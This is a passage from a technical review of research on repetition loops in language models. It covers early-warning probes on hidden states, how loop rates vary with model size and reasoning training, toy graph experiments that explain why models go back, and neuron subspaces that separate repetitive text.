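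A failure to finish isn't necessarily a loop, and the probe may only have detected the problem's difficulty. Later problems in this contest are harder, and in an earlier run on the same problems, problem number correlated at 0.43 with whether the model finished. That correlation implies an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.75 for problem number alone, well above the probe's 0.61. The probe's result is weak evidence that the outcome is visible in the hidden state by token 150.

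### Alarms measured against checked onsets

De Negri and colleagues ran the most careful test of early warning so far. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which are chat models without special training for long reasoning. They used a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.9 and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The loops arose from ordinary sampling, not from greedy decoding or prompts designed to cause them. In the main test set, 3.2% of Apertus's responses looped, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's.

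The onset was the first token of the first cycle, even if later cycles repeated the pattern in different words. One person checked every onset in the test sets. This mattered most for Apertus, where the language-model judge had placed ten of 139 onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late. Those errors would have made alarms raised after a loop had started look like advance warnings.

The main monitor was a linear probe applied to one layer's hidden state at every token. De Negri and colleagues call it a frozen probe because it leaves the model unchanged. They trained it to respond before a loop began by labelling tokens as positive from 256 tokens before the onset. They then chose the threshold on separate validation data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm, and kept it fixed for the test. On the main test set, the false-alarm rates were 5.2% to 5.6%.

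The probes flagged at least 99% of the loops in every model. For each monitor, the table shows the share of flagged loops in which the first alarm came before the onset.

| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Repeated n-grams in a long window | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Number of times one n-gram recurs | 14% | 30% | 7% |
| Low entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
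| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |

The frozen probe's median first alarm came 172 tokens before the onset in Apertus and 137 before it in Llama, but 108 after it in Mistral. These leads are much shorter than the 1,300 to 1,900 tokens that Duan and colleagues reported. Different models and tasks may explain some of the gap. De Negri and colleagues also measured to the start of the pattern, while Duan and colleagues measured to the start of exact repetition, so one would expect a large gap if the longer leads included a semantic loop.

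De Negri and colleagues conclude that no text or confidence measure warned much more often than random alarms. Their comparison somewhat understates how well those measures do, because random alarms flagged only about a third of the loops and the table leaves out the rest. Random alarms came before the onset in 8% of all loops in Apertus, 10% in Llama and 6% in Mistral. Repeated n-grams in a long window did so in about 28%, 35% and 20%, so they give some advance warning. They seem to identify responses that are repetitive throughout, since they also flag many tokens long before the onset. The probes' advantage over repeated n-grams is large in Apertus, moderate in Llama and small in Mistral.

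In Apertus and Llama, the probes also raised alarms more often as the loop approached. In Apertus, the frozen probe flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the loop began and 6% of earlier tokens. The figures for Llama were 9% and 3%. In Mistral they were 3% and 5%, so the alarms gave no sign of an approaching loop.

The choice of layer matters much more for early warning than for classification. In Apertus, AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that were flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. Out of 32 layers, the best for the frozen probes was layer 15 in Apertus and Llama and layer 5 in Mistral. Duan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues read only the last layer, so they may have missed the clearest early signs.

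De Negri and colleagues also trained adapted probes, which add small trainable changes to the layers below the probe. An adapted probe needs its own pass through those layers because the model that writes the text must stay unchanged. The best adapted probes gave early alarms in 72% of the flagged loops in Apertus, 66% in Llama and 39% in Mistral. In Apertus and Llama, then, most of the early warning was already available from the unmodified hidden states. The adapted probes flagged many more tokens, but a large share of these were more than 256 tokens before the onset.

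### Length and unfamiliar prompts

By definition, every looping response in this data ran to the 4,096-token limit. A rule that raises an alarm at the last token of any response reaching the limit therefore had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all three models. But the alarm always came too late to warn of a loop, a median of about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after onset.

Response length could also explain part of the early warning. The timing of that rule implies that the median loop began around token 820 in Apertus, 1,140 in Llama and 410 in Mistral. Healthy responses probably averaged about 500 to 650 tokens. This estimate comes from the random alarms, which had the same chance of firing at every token and went off in 5% of healthy responses but about a third of the 4,096-token ones. Loops in Apertus and Llama therefore tended to start after most healthy responses had ended, so a probe could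 often be right just by detecting that a response was unusually long. Loops in Mistral tended to start earlier, and the probes gave little warning there.

De Negri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. On healthy responses, all their probes flagged more tokens as the response got longer. One result is hard to attribute to length alone: on Apertus, the adapted probes flagged more tokens in looping responses, even long before the loop began, than in healthy responses at any of the first 2,048 positions. On Llama, however, the adapted probes flagged healthy text at the same rate as looping text once the healthy text was long enough.

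The study doesn't compare its probes with a simple length alarm, which would go off whenever a response exceeds the length that only 5% of healthy responses reach. Such an alarm would warn of every loop that starts after that point. The study could also match each looping response with a healthy one that is still running at the same token, and test whether the probes can distinguish the two before the loop starts. If the probes still did well, the hidden states would clearly contain information beyond length.

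The frozen probes also did worse when De Negri and colleagues tested them on competitive programming and medical reasoning, which had been held out of their training data. The share of flagged loops with an early alarm fell from 66% to 46% in Apertus, from 59% to 20% in Llama and from 26% to 12% in Mistral. For random alarms, the shares were 22%, 14% and 20%. The median first alarm now came after the onset in all three models, although the probes still eventually flagged at least 96% of the loops. Their ability to detect loops in progress carried over to new tasks much better than their ability to predict them.

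Results for the adapted probes on these prompts varied widely. In Apertus, one adapted probe raised an alarm before all 24 loops, with a median lead of 632 tokens, and raised false alarms on only 0.2% of healthy responses. However, 23 of the loops came from programming problems. In Llama, an adapted probe gave early alarms for 95% of the flagged loops on programming problems but only 2% of those on medical problems. In Mistral, the result changed greatly between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

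The signal varied even among familiar kinds of prompts. Llama's frozen probe gave early alarms in about two thirds of flagged loops on two large sets of mathematics problems, but in only 26% on a set of instruction-following tasks. There may be no general sign of an approaching loop, and a probe may instead learn signs of trouble specific to particular kinds of task, such as a stalled proof.

### How often an alarm would be right

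The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common loops are. Duan and colleagues tested equal numbers of looping and non-looping responses. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the alarm detected 76% of loops and went off in 28% of non-looping responses, so about 73% of the alarms in such a test are correct. Loops are much rarer in ordinary use. If only 3.2% of responses loop, as in Apertus, then 1,000 responses include 32 that loop and 968 that don't. The alarm would catch about 24 of the loops in time and go off in 271 of the non-looping responses, so about 8% of alarms would be correct.

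The next table shows the same calculation for Apertus's frozen probe at three thresholds. The target is the false-alarm rate on the validation data, but the calculation uses the slightly higher rates on the test set. It excludes alarms that came after a loop began.

| Alarm | Loops caught before onset | Healthy responses with an alarm | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 24 | 271 | 8% |
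| Frozen probe, 1% target | 13 | 14 | 50% |
| Frozen probe, 5% target | 21 | 54 | 28% |
| Frozen probe, 10% target | 24 | 104 | 19% |

This comparison is only illustrative. The cumulative-sum figures come from a reasoning model on tasks chosen to provoke loops, with greedy decoding and a later onset, and nobody has tested that alarm on Apertus. Its false-positive rate might be much lower on ordinary prompts, which rarely lead to long chains of failed attempts. The probe's precision would also change with the loop rate. If only 0.2% of responses looped, as on the held-out prompts, and the error rates of the 5% setting stayed the same, about 2% of its early alarms would be correct. But the false-alarm rate on those prompts fell to about 0.3%, which brings the share back up to around a quarter.

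The 1% setting gives the most reliable alarms, but more than half of the loops start before the alarm. The median first alarm came 38 tokens after the onset in Apertus, 250 in Llama and 300 in Mistral. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Ending the response whenever the 5% setting raises an alarm would cut off 54 healthy answers to prevent 21 loops. Resampling the next few hundred tokens would do much less harm. De Negri and colleagues suggest interventions of this kind but have not tried them.

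## Model size and post-training

Larger models might loop less because they get stuck less often, and post-training might change how often a model gets stuck or how its hidden states behave when it does. There is fairly good evidence on loop rates but much less on hidden states.

### Loop rates by size

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench to provoke loops. It has 100 problems of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are arithmetic: square roots, long division and successive approximation by Newton's iteration. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes.

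The table shows loop rates for two series of reasoning models under the paper's "balanced" decoding setting. The R1-distilled models are Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text generated by its much larger reasoning model, R1.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
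| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between size and looping, and conclude that loops come from the way models generate text rather than from limited capacity. But Qwen3's total stayed nearly constant only because statement loops fell by six percentage points from 8 to 32 billion parameters while numerical loops rose by nearly eight. With 700 problems per model, both changes are more than three times their standard error. A correlation across all models also mixes families whose rates differ for reasons other than size, and this can easily hide a trend within each family.

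The models in each series differ in more than size. The 7B distilled model started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, while the 14B and 32B models started from the general versions. The Qwen team distilled the two smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones but put the 32B model through the full post-training process. So the table suggests, but doesn't prove, that statement loops are rarer in larger models.

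Pipis and colleagues found a clearer effect of size. They tested nine reasoning models on 60 problems from a high-school mathematics contest, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures and a limit of about 30,000 tokens. Under greedy decoding, the R1-distilled Qwen models looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. The rates for OpenThinker3 were 30% at 1.5 billion and 10% at 7 billion. When they required a 30-gram to appear 60 times instead of 20, the rates for the three Qwen models were 72%, 41% and 22%. The pattern was the same for questions from biology, physics and chemistry.

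The two studies measured different things. Pipis and colleagues compared models within families and counted only verbatim loops, in contest problems that rarely call for long strings of digits. LoopBench includes 300 arithmetic problems, and its numerical loops don't become rarer as models get larger. Decoding also matters a great deal. Duan and colleagues found that the 7B distilled model looped only 6.7% of the time on the 30 contest problems from 2025 under their balanced setting.

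Every model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped less as temperature rose. Most also looped more on hard problems than on easy ones. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest third of problems and 13% of the easiest third. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was the exception, because it often solved the problem and then kept repeating "We'll produce answer in plain text." A loop therefore doesn't always start from a failure to make progress, which Duan and colleagues argue is how statement loops start.

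All these rates are for models available by January 2026. The smallest and the 31B versions of the newer Gemma 4 looped about equally often before Lazaridis and colleagues edited them. This shows that a newer, larger model can still loop as often as a small one on questions it can't answer. It doesn't measure how often Gemma 4 loops in ordinary use, because the prompts were lists known to cause trouble.

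### Why a reasoning model goes back

Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to what they call errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on text generated by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that looped in only 4% of greedy responses. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would also loop in 4%, but OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, so it must have learned some of QwQ-32B's probabilities wrongly.

Their main explanation is that a correct next step is often hard to learn, while going back is easy. Suppose the teacher goes back with probability p and otherwise takes the correct step, which varies between problems and is equally often each of n possible steps. A student that can't tell these problems apart has to use the same probabilities for all of them. It then fits the training text best by going back with probability p and taking each possible step forward with probability (1 − p)/n.

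With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student goes back with probability 0.3 and takes each of the five forward steps with probability 0.14. The teacher moves forward 70% of the time, but greedy decoding from the student always goes back. With only two forward steps, each would have probability 0.35 and greedy decoding would move forward. On this account, smaller models loop more because they confuse more situations with each other, which makes n larger.

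To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a Transformer with about 85 million parameters to navigate small graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a central node, and five separate paths run from there to five end nodes. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and the name of the goal. Its training examples are walks that move one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. The right move is easy to learn at most nodes because only one step leads forward, but at the central node the model has to work out which of the five paths leads to the goal.

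Under greedy decoding, the model mostly walked back and forth between the start and the central node. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, fewer than the 20% expected from picking a path at random. When Pipis and colleagues shortened the paths, which makes the right one easier to identify, these loops disappeared.

Raising the temperature kept the model from getting stuck but didn't teach it the right path. When the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at a temperature of 1, and its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Among real models, the OpenThinker3 students similarly wrote longer responses than their teacher, even at temperatures where they rarely looped.

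The second explanation covers models that keep repeating the same mistake. Here, Pipis and colleagues trained the model on walks that chose one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. The model learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2 for each path, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. The top-ranked option was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the central node, whereas independent errors would give about 20%. Greedy decoding therefore kept trying the same path and reached the goal in only 44% of cases, compared with about 99% for sampling.

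The second-ranked option was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never chose it, so the model wasn't just reinforcing its earlier choices. It is less clear that errors caused the loops, because a model that learned a probability of exactly 0.2 for each path would produce a five-way tie, and a fixed tie-breaking rule would also choose the same path each time. The loops disappeared when the training walks slightly favoured paths not yet taken, which made a new path the most probable choice.

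Neither explanation requires an attractor. The model returns to an earlier situation, where the probabilities are much the same, and makes the same choice. Self-reinforcement then makes the loop harder to leave, and the graph experiments suggest how a model might learn to reinforce its own repetition. In the ordinary version of the first experiment, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant no matter how often the model had already gone back. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, that probability climbed towards 1 as the model looped. Self-reinforcement is apparently not inevitable in a Transformer, but very little repetitive training text is enough to produce it.

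These results come from a corrected version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues retrained the models affected by a padding error in the first version's graph experiments. This changed some details, including the strength of self-reinforcement in the second experiment, but not the main conclusions.

The evidence from real models is more limited. For the contest problem about two-letter words, Pipis and colleagues cut off the student's text just before its final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it. The student looped in all five greedy continuations and the teacher in none. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's. The text before the loop was therefore not enough to make every model loop. However, this is only one problem,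 and the teacher is better at mathematics in general.

### What replaces a loop

A model that loops less may still fail just as often. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treated repetition as one of three ways models fall back when they are uncertain, along with degenerate text and hallucination, in which the model states something false. They compared models within the same family and found that failures shifted from repetition to degenerate text and then to hallucination in models that had more parameters, had trained on more text, or had learned to follow instructions.

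Within a single response, even the best models went from hallucination to degenerate text and finally to repetition as uncertainty increased. Random sampling reduced repetition but increased hallucinations, which are harder to detect. If these findings hold, a large model may loop less on a question it can't answer because it invents an answer instead.

Many reasoning models loop more than earlier, less advanced instruction-tuned models. They may keep generating attempts at a problem where an older model would have given a wrong answer.

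### Models that share a base

On LoopBench, statement loops occurred in at most 3% of responses from base and instruction-tuned models, but in up to 45% of responses from reasoning models. The 45% rate came from R1-distilled Qwen 7B, which is built on a mathematical version of Qwen2.5. LoopBench includes no other model with that base, so its results can't show that post-training caused the gap.

| Shared base | Version | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
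|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| | Qwen3 post-training | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| | Distilled from a later R1 | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| | Qwen3 post-training | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 0% |
| | R1-distilled | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| | QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| | R1-distilled | 14.0% | 36.0% |
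| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| | R1-distilled | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Base | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 25.0% | 0% |

Training a model to reason increased statement loops in every case. It had no consistent effect on numerical loops, which occur in all kinds of models. This is good evidence that most statement loops come from reasoning training rather than from the base model. Part of the increase may come from longer outputs alone, because a model that stops after a few hundred tokens has little opportunity to retry the same approach twenty times, however prone it is to repetition.

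The kind of reasoning training matters too. QwQ-32B and the 32B R1-distilled model have the same size and base model, but their statement loop rates were 5.8% and 36.0%. On Pipis and colleagues' contest problems, they looped 4% and 37% of the time under greedy decoding. QwQ learned largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own attempts and is rewarded for correct ones. This should discourage loops, because an attempt that loops endlessly is never rewarded. DeepSeek trained the other model only to imitate text, so it was never trained on its own loops. But the two models also learned from different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

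In the only closer comparison, reinforcement learning did not reduce looping. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is Phi-4-reasoning with a short additional phase of reinforcement learning, looped in 45% of greedy responses to the contest problems, compared with 43% for Phi-4-reasoning. On LoopBench, the rates were about 42% and 41%.

Duan and colleagues also tested six models through their developers' online interfaces, with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised the rate of statement loops in all six, but only to between 0.3% and 4.9%. It reduced numerical loops in five. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had the lowest totals, at about 5% with thinking on. Some services show only a summary of the model's reasoning, so loops in the hidden part may go uncounted.

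### A chart of repetition states

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* examines what post-training changes inside a model, which loop rates don't show. It locates the neuron activations that distinguish repetitive text and follows them through training. The study covers 23 models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. As in Hiraoka and Inui's study, a repetitive text contains the same ten tokens three times at equal intervals. The repetition must come after at least 50 tokens of ordinary text. For each model, the method has three steps.

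1. It averages the activation of every feed-forward neuron over the relevant stretch of each text.
2. It trains a linear classifier to separate repetitive texts from others, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. It keeps the neurons with positive weights.
3. It finds the directions in which these neurons' joint activations vary most, and keeps as many as are needed for 90% of the variance. The paper calls the resulting subspace a chart.

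The classifier kept only 20 to 61 neurons per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 26 out of more than 450,000. It classified 96% to 99% of texts correctly in the models for which the paper reports accuracy. The charts had 8 to 27 dimensions.

The charts that the paper describes as strongly compressed needed, on average, 17 dimensions for 37 neurons. Most of the compression comes from selecting so few neurons, since a chart built from 26 neurons can't have more than 26 dimensions. This compression is different from the collapse during generation that Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe.

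A second kind of chart replaces each activation with the size of the neuron's contribution relative to the layer's output. The paper defines this relative contribution as a signed quantity, so a neuron can oppose the layer's output, but the reported experiments use only its magnitude.

To test whether the charts affect behaviour, the researchers scaled the selected neurons in some runs and, in others, amplified the part of their activations that lies in the chart. Both interventions increased repetition in all 23 models, although the effect sometimes levelled off or reversed slightly at high strengths. The effect was modest near the model's normal state, where doubling the chart component raised the log-odds of repetition by 0.19 on average, enough to move a probability of 86% to about 88%. As with repetition neurons, the increase alone is weak evidence that natural loops depend on these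 components.

### Before and after training

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to repeat itself either more or less. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Others used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to prefer one response in a pair over the other. A third set applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning.

A chart's overlap with the base model's chart measures how far it had moved. The overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The table also gives the probability that the trained model assigned to repetitive text and the share of repeated three-character sequences in its output.

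| Training | Overlap with base chart | Probability of repetitive text | Repetition in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, towards repetition | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Supervised, away from it | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| DPO, towards repetition | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| DPO, away from it | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Supervised then DPO, towards | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Supervised then DPO, away | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

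The paper repeated the experiment for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Supervised fine-tuning gave overlaps of 0.77 and 0.80, and DPO gave 0.94 both times. The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning rewrites the chart, while reward training mostly reweights it, changing how the model's states are distributed within the chart or how strongly they affect the output. DPO after supervised fine-tuning did not restore the chart.

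The difference in overlap is large and appears for both behaviours, but for repetition it may only reflect how much each method changed the model. DPO hardly affected repetition. Elsewhere the paper reports a baseline repetition probability of 0.91 for the base model, and the two DPO runs ended at 0.92 and 0.88. In its output, the model trained towards repetition repeated slightly less than the one trained away from it. A training run that barely changes the behaviour would probably leave its chart in place. A fair test would compare supervised and DPO runs that changed repetition by the same amount.

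The overlap figures for repetition may also reflect only how many directions differ between two charts, not how far a chart moved. The paper also reports a distance between charts. Together, the overlap and distance imply that these charts had 22 to 25 dimensions, not the nine that cover 90% of the variance in the base model. Two 25-dimensional subspaces that share 24 directions and are orthogonal in the last have an overlap of 24/25, or 0.96, and a mean angle of 90/25, or 3.6 degrees. DPO towards repetition gave 0.96 and 3.59 degrees. If two directions differ, the figures are 0.92 and 7.2 degrees, exactly those for DPO away from repetition.

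The simplest explanation is that each chart included nearly every direction its selected neurons allow, and the classifier replaced one or two neurons after DPO. If so, it replaced about seven of 24 after supervised fine-tuning. Classifiers of this kind often swap one neuron for another with similar activity when the data change slightly. Interpreting the overlaps requires knowing how many neurons change when the classifier is fitted to new texts from the unchanged base model.

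By another measure, "rewriting" seems too strong a word in the case of repetition. After supervised fine-tuning, the base model's chart still separated repetitive texts from others about 94% as well as the new chart did. The figure fell to 90% and 70% in the two runs that added DPO.

The claim about reweighting has less support than the claim about movement. The paper's occupancy measure compares how far repetitive and other states lie from the chart's centre, not how often the model enters a region. According to its main text, the overlaps don't establish which mechanism changed the behaviour, and both occupancy and the strength of the effect on the output depend on the condition and the estimation method. All the "reward" runs used DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of responses, so the results don't show what happens when reinforcement learning turns a base model into a reasoning model.

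Informal experiments with checkpoints of Olmo, an open family of models, suggest that preference training can have a much larger effect on looping. Two copies of the same checkpoint talked for 30 turns with no set topic. Early in supervised fine-tuning, they repeated short phrases, and at a later checkpoint they passed the same paragraphs back and forth word for word. After preference training with DPO, the conversations were much more varied. Late in reinforcement learning, many conversations gradually became sparse and meditative, and some copies of the final models said goodbye over and over in different words, which resembles a semantic loop. The experiments included only about five conversations per checkpoint and did not measure hidden states, so they describe the text but do not test the charts.

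### Paths into the repetition region

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* also follows individual texts token by token. It plots the chart's first two dimensions and colours each area by whether repetitive or ordinary states are more common there. It then draws the path of the model's activations through nine texts that ended in repetition. It does the same with the contribution charts for six of those texts.

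All nine paths led mainly from the ordinary area or its edge into the repetitive area. Some crossed directly, while others curved, turned back or made small loops. These varied routes are compatible with the paper's description of the pattern as "attractor-like", since paths can enter an attractor's basin from many directions.

This result is also compatible with there being no attractor. The chart uses neurons chosen because they distinguish repetitive text, so the path has to end up in the repetitive area once the text repeats. More interestingly, several paths began to move there during the first occurrence of the repeated span, before there was any repetition of it to respond to.

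The movement counts as early if onset is defined as the start of the second cycle, as in this paper, but not if it is defined as the start of the first, as in the study by De Negri and colleagues. A sentence may also enter the repetitive area because it is bland or closely resembles earlier sentences, and the model may then continue normally. A comparison with paths from texts that never repeated is needed to show how often this happens.

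### Size and hidden states

The chart statistics are the broadest evidence on whether loops look different inside larger models. The table gives them for two series of base models. The last two columns show the baseline probability of repetition and how much the log-odds of repetition rise when the chart component doubles.

| Model | Neurons selected | Dimensions of chart | Baseline probability | Effect of doubling |
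|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31 | 16 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48 | 26 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 16 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 27 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

The number of dimensions shows no trend with model size. The effect of the chart was weakest in the largest model of each series, perhaps because larger models spread the same function over more neurons than the classifier selected. The baseline probability rose slightly with size. This seems to conflict with the lower loop rates of larger reasoning models, unless larger models are less likely to start repeating but no less likely to continue. Instruction tuning lowered the baseline in nine of the ten pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

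These figures describe where repetitive texts lie in a chart, but not the main signatures in the attractor account. No published study appears to have compared several sizes of one model family to see how closely hidden states return from cycle to cycle, how far their dimension falls, or how early a probe can detect a loop. Duan and colleagues compared hidden states between cycles in only two models, from different families. The early-warning probes gave very different results in Apertus, Llama and Mistral, although all three have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Differences between families could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

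Larger models also loop less often, which makes the comparison harder. Their remaining loops probably come from harder problems and start later in the text, and both differences could change the hidden states. Giving every model the same repeated text would remove these differences, but it would test how each model responds to repetition rather than how its own loops begin.
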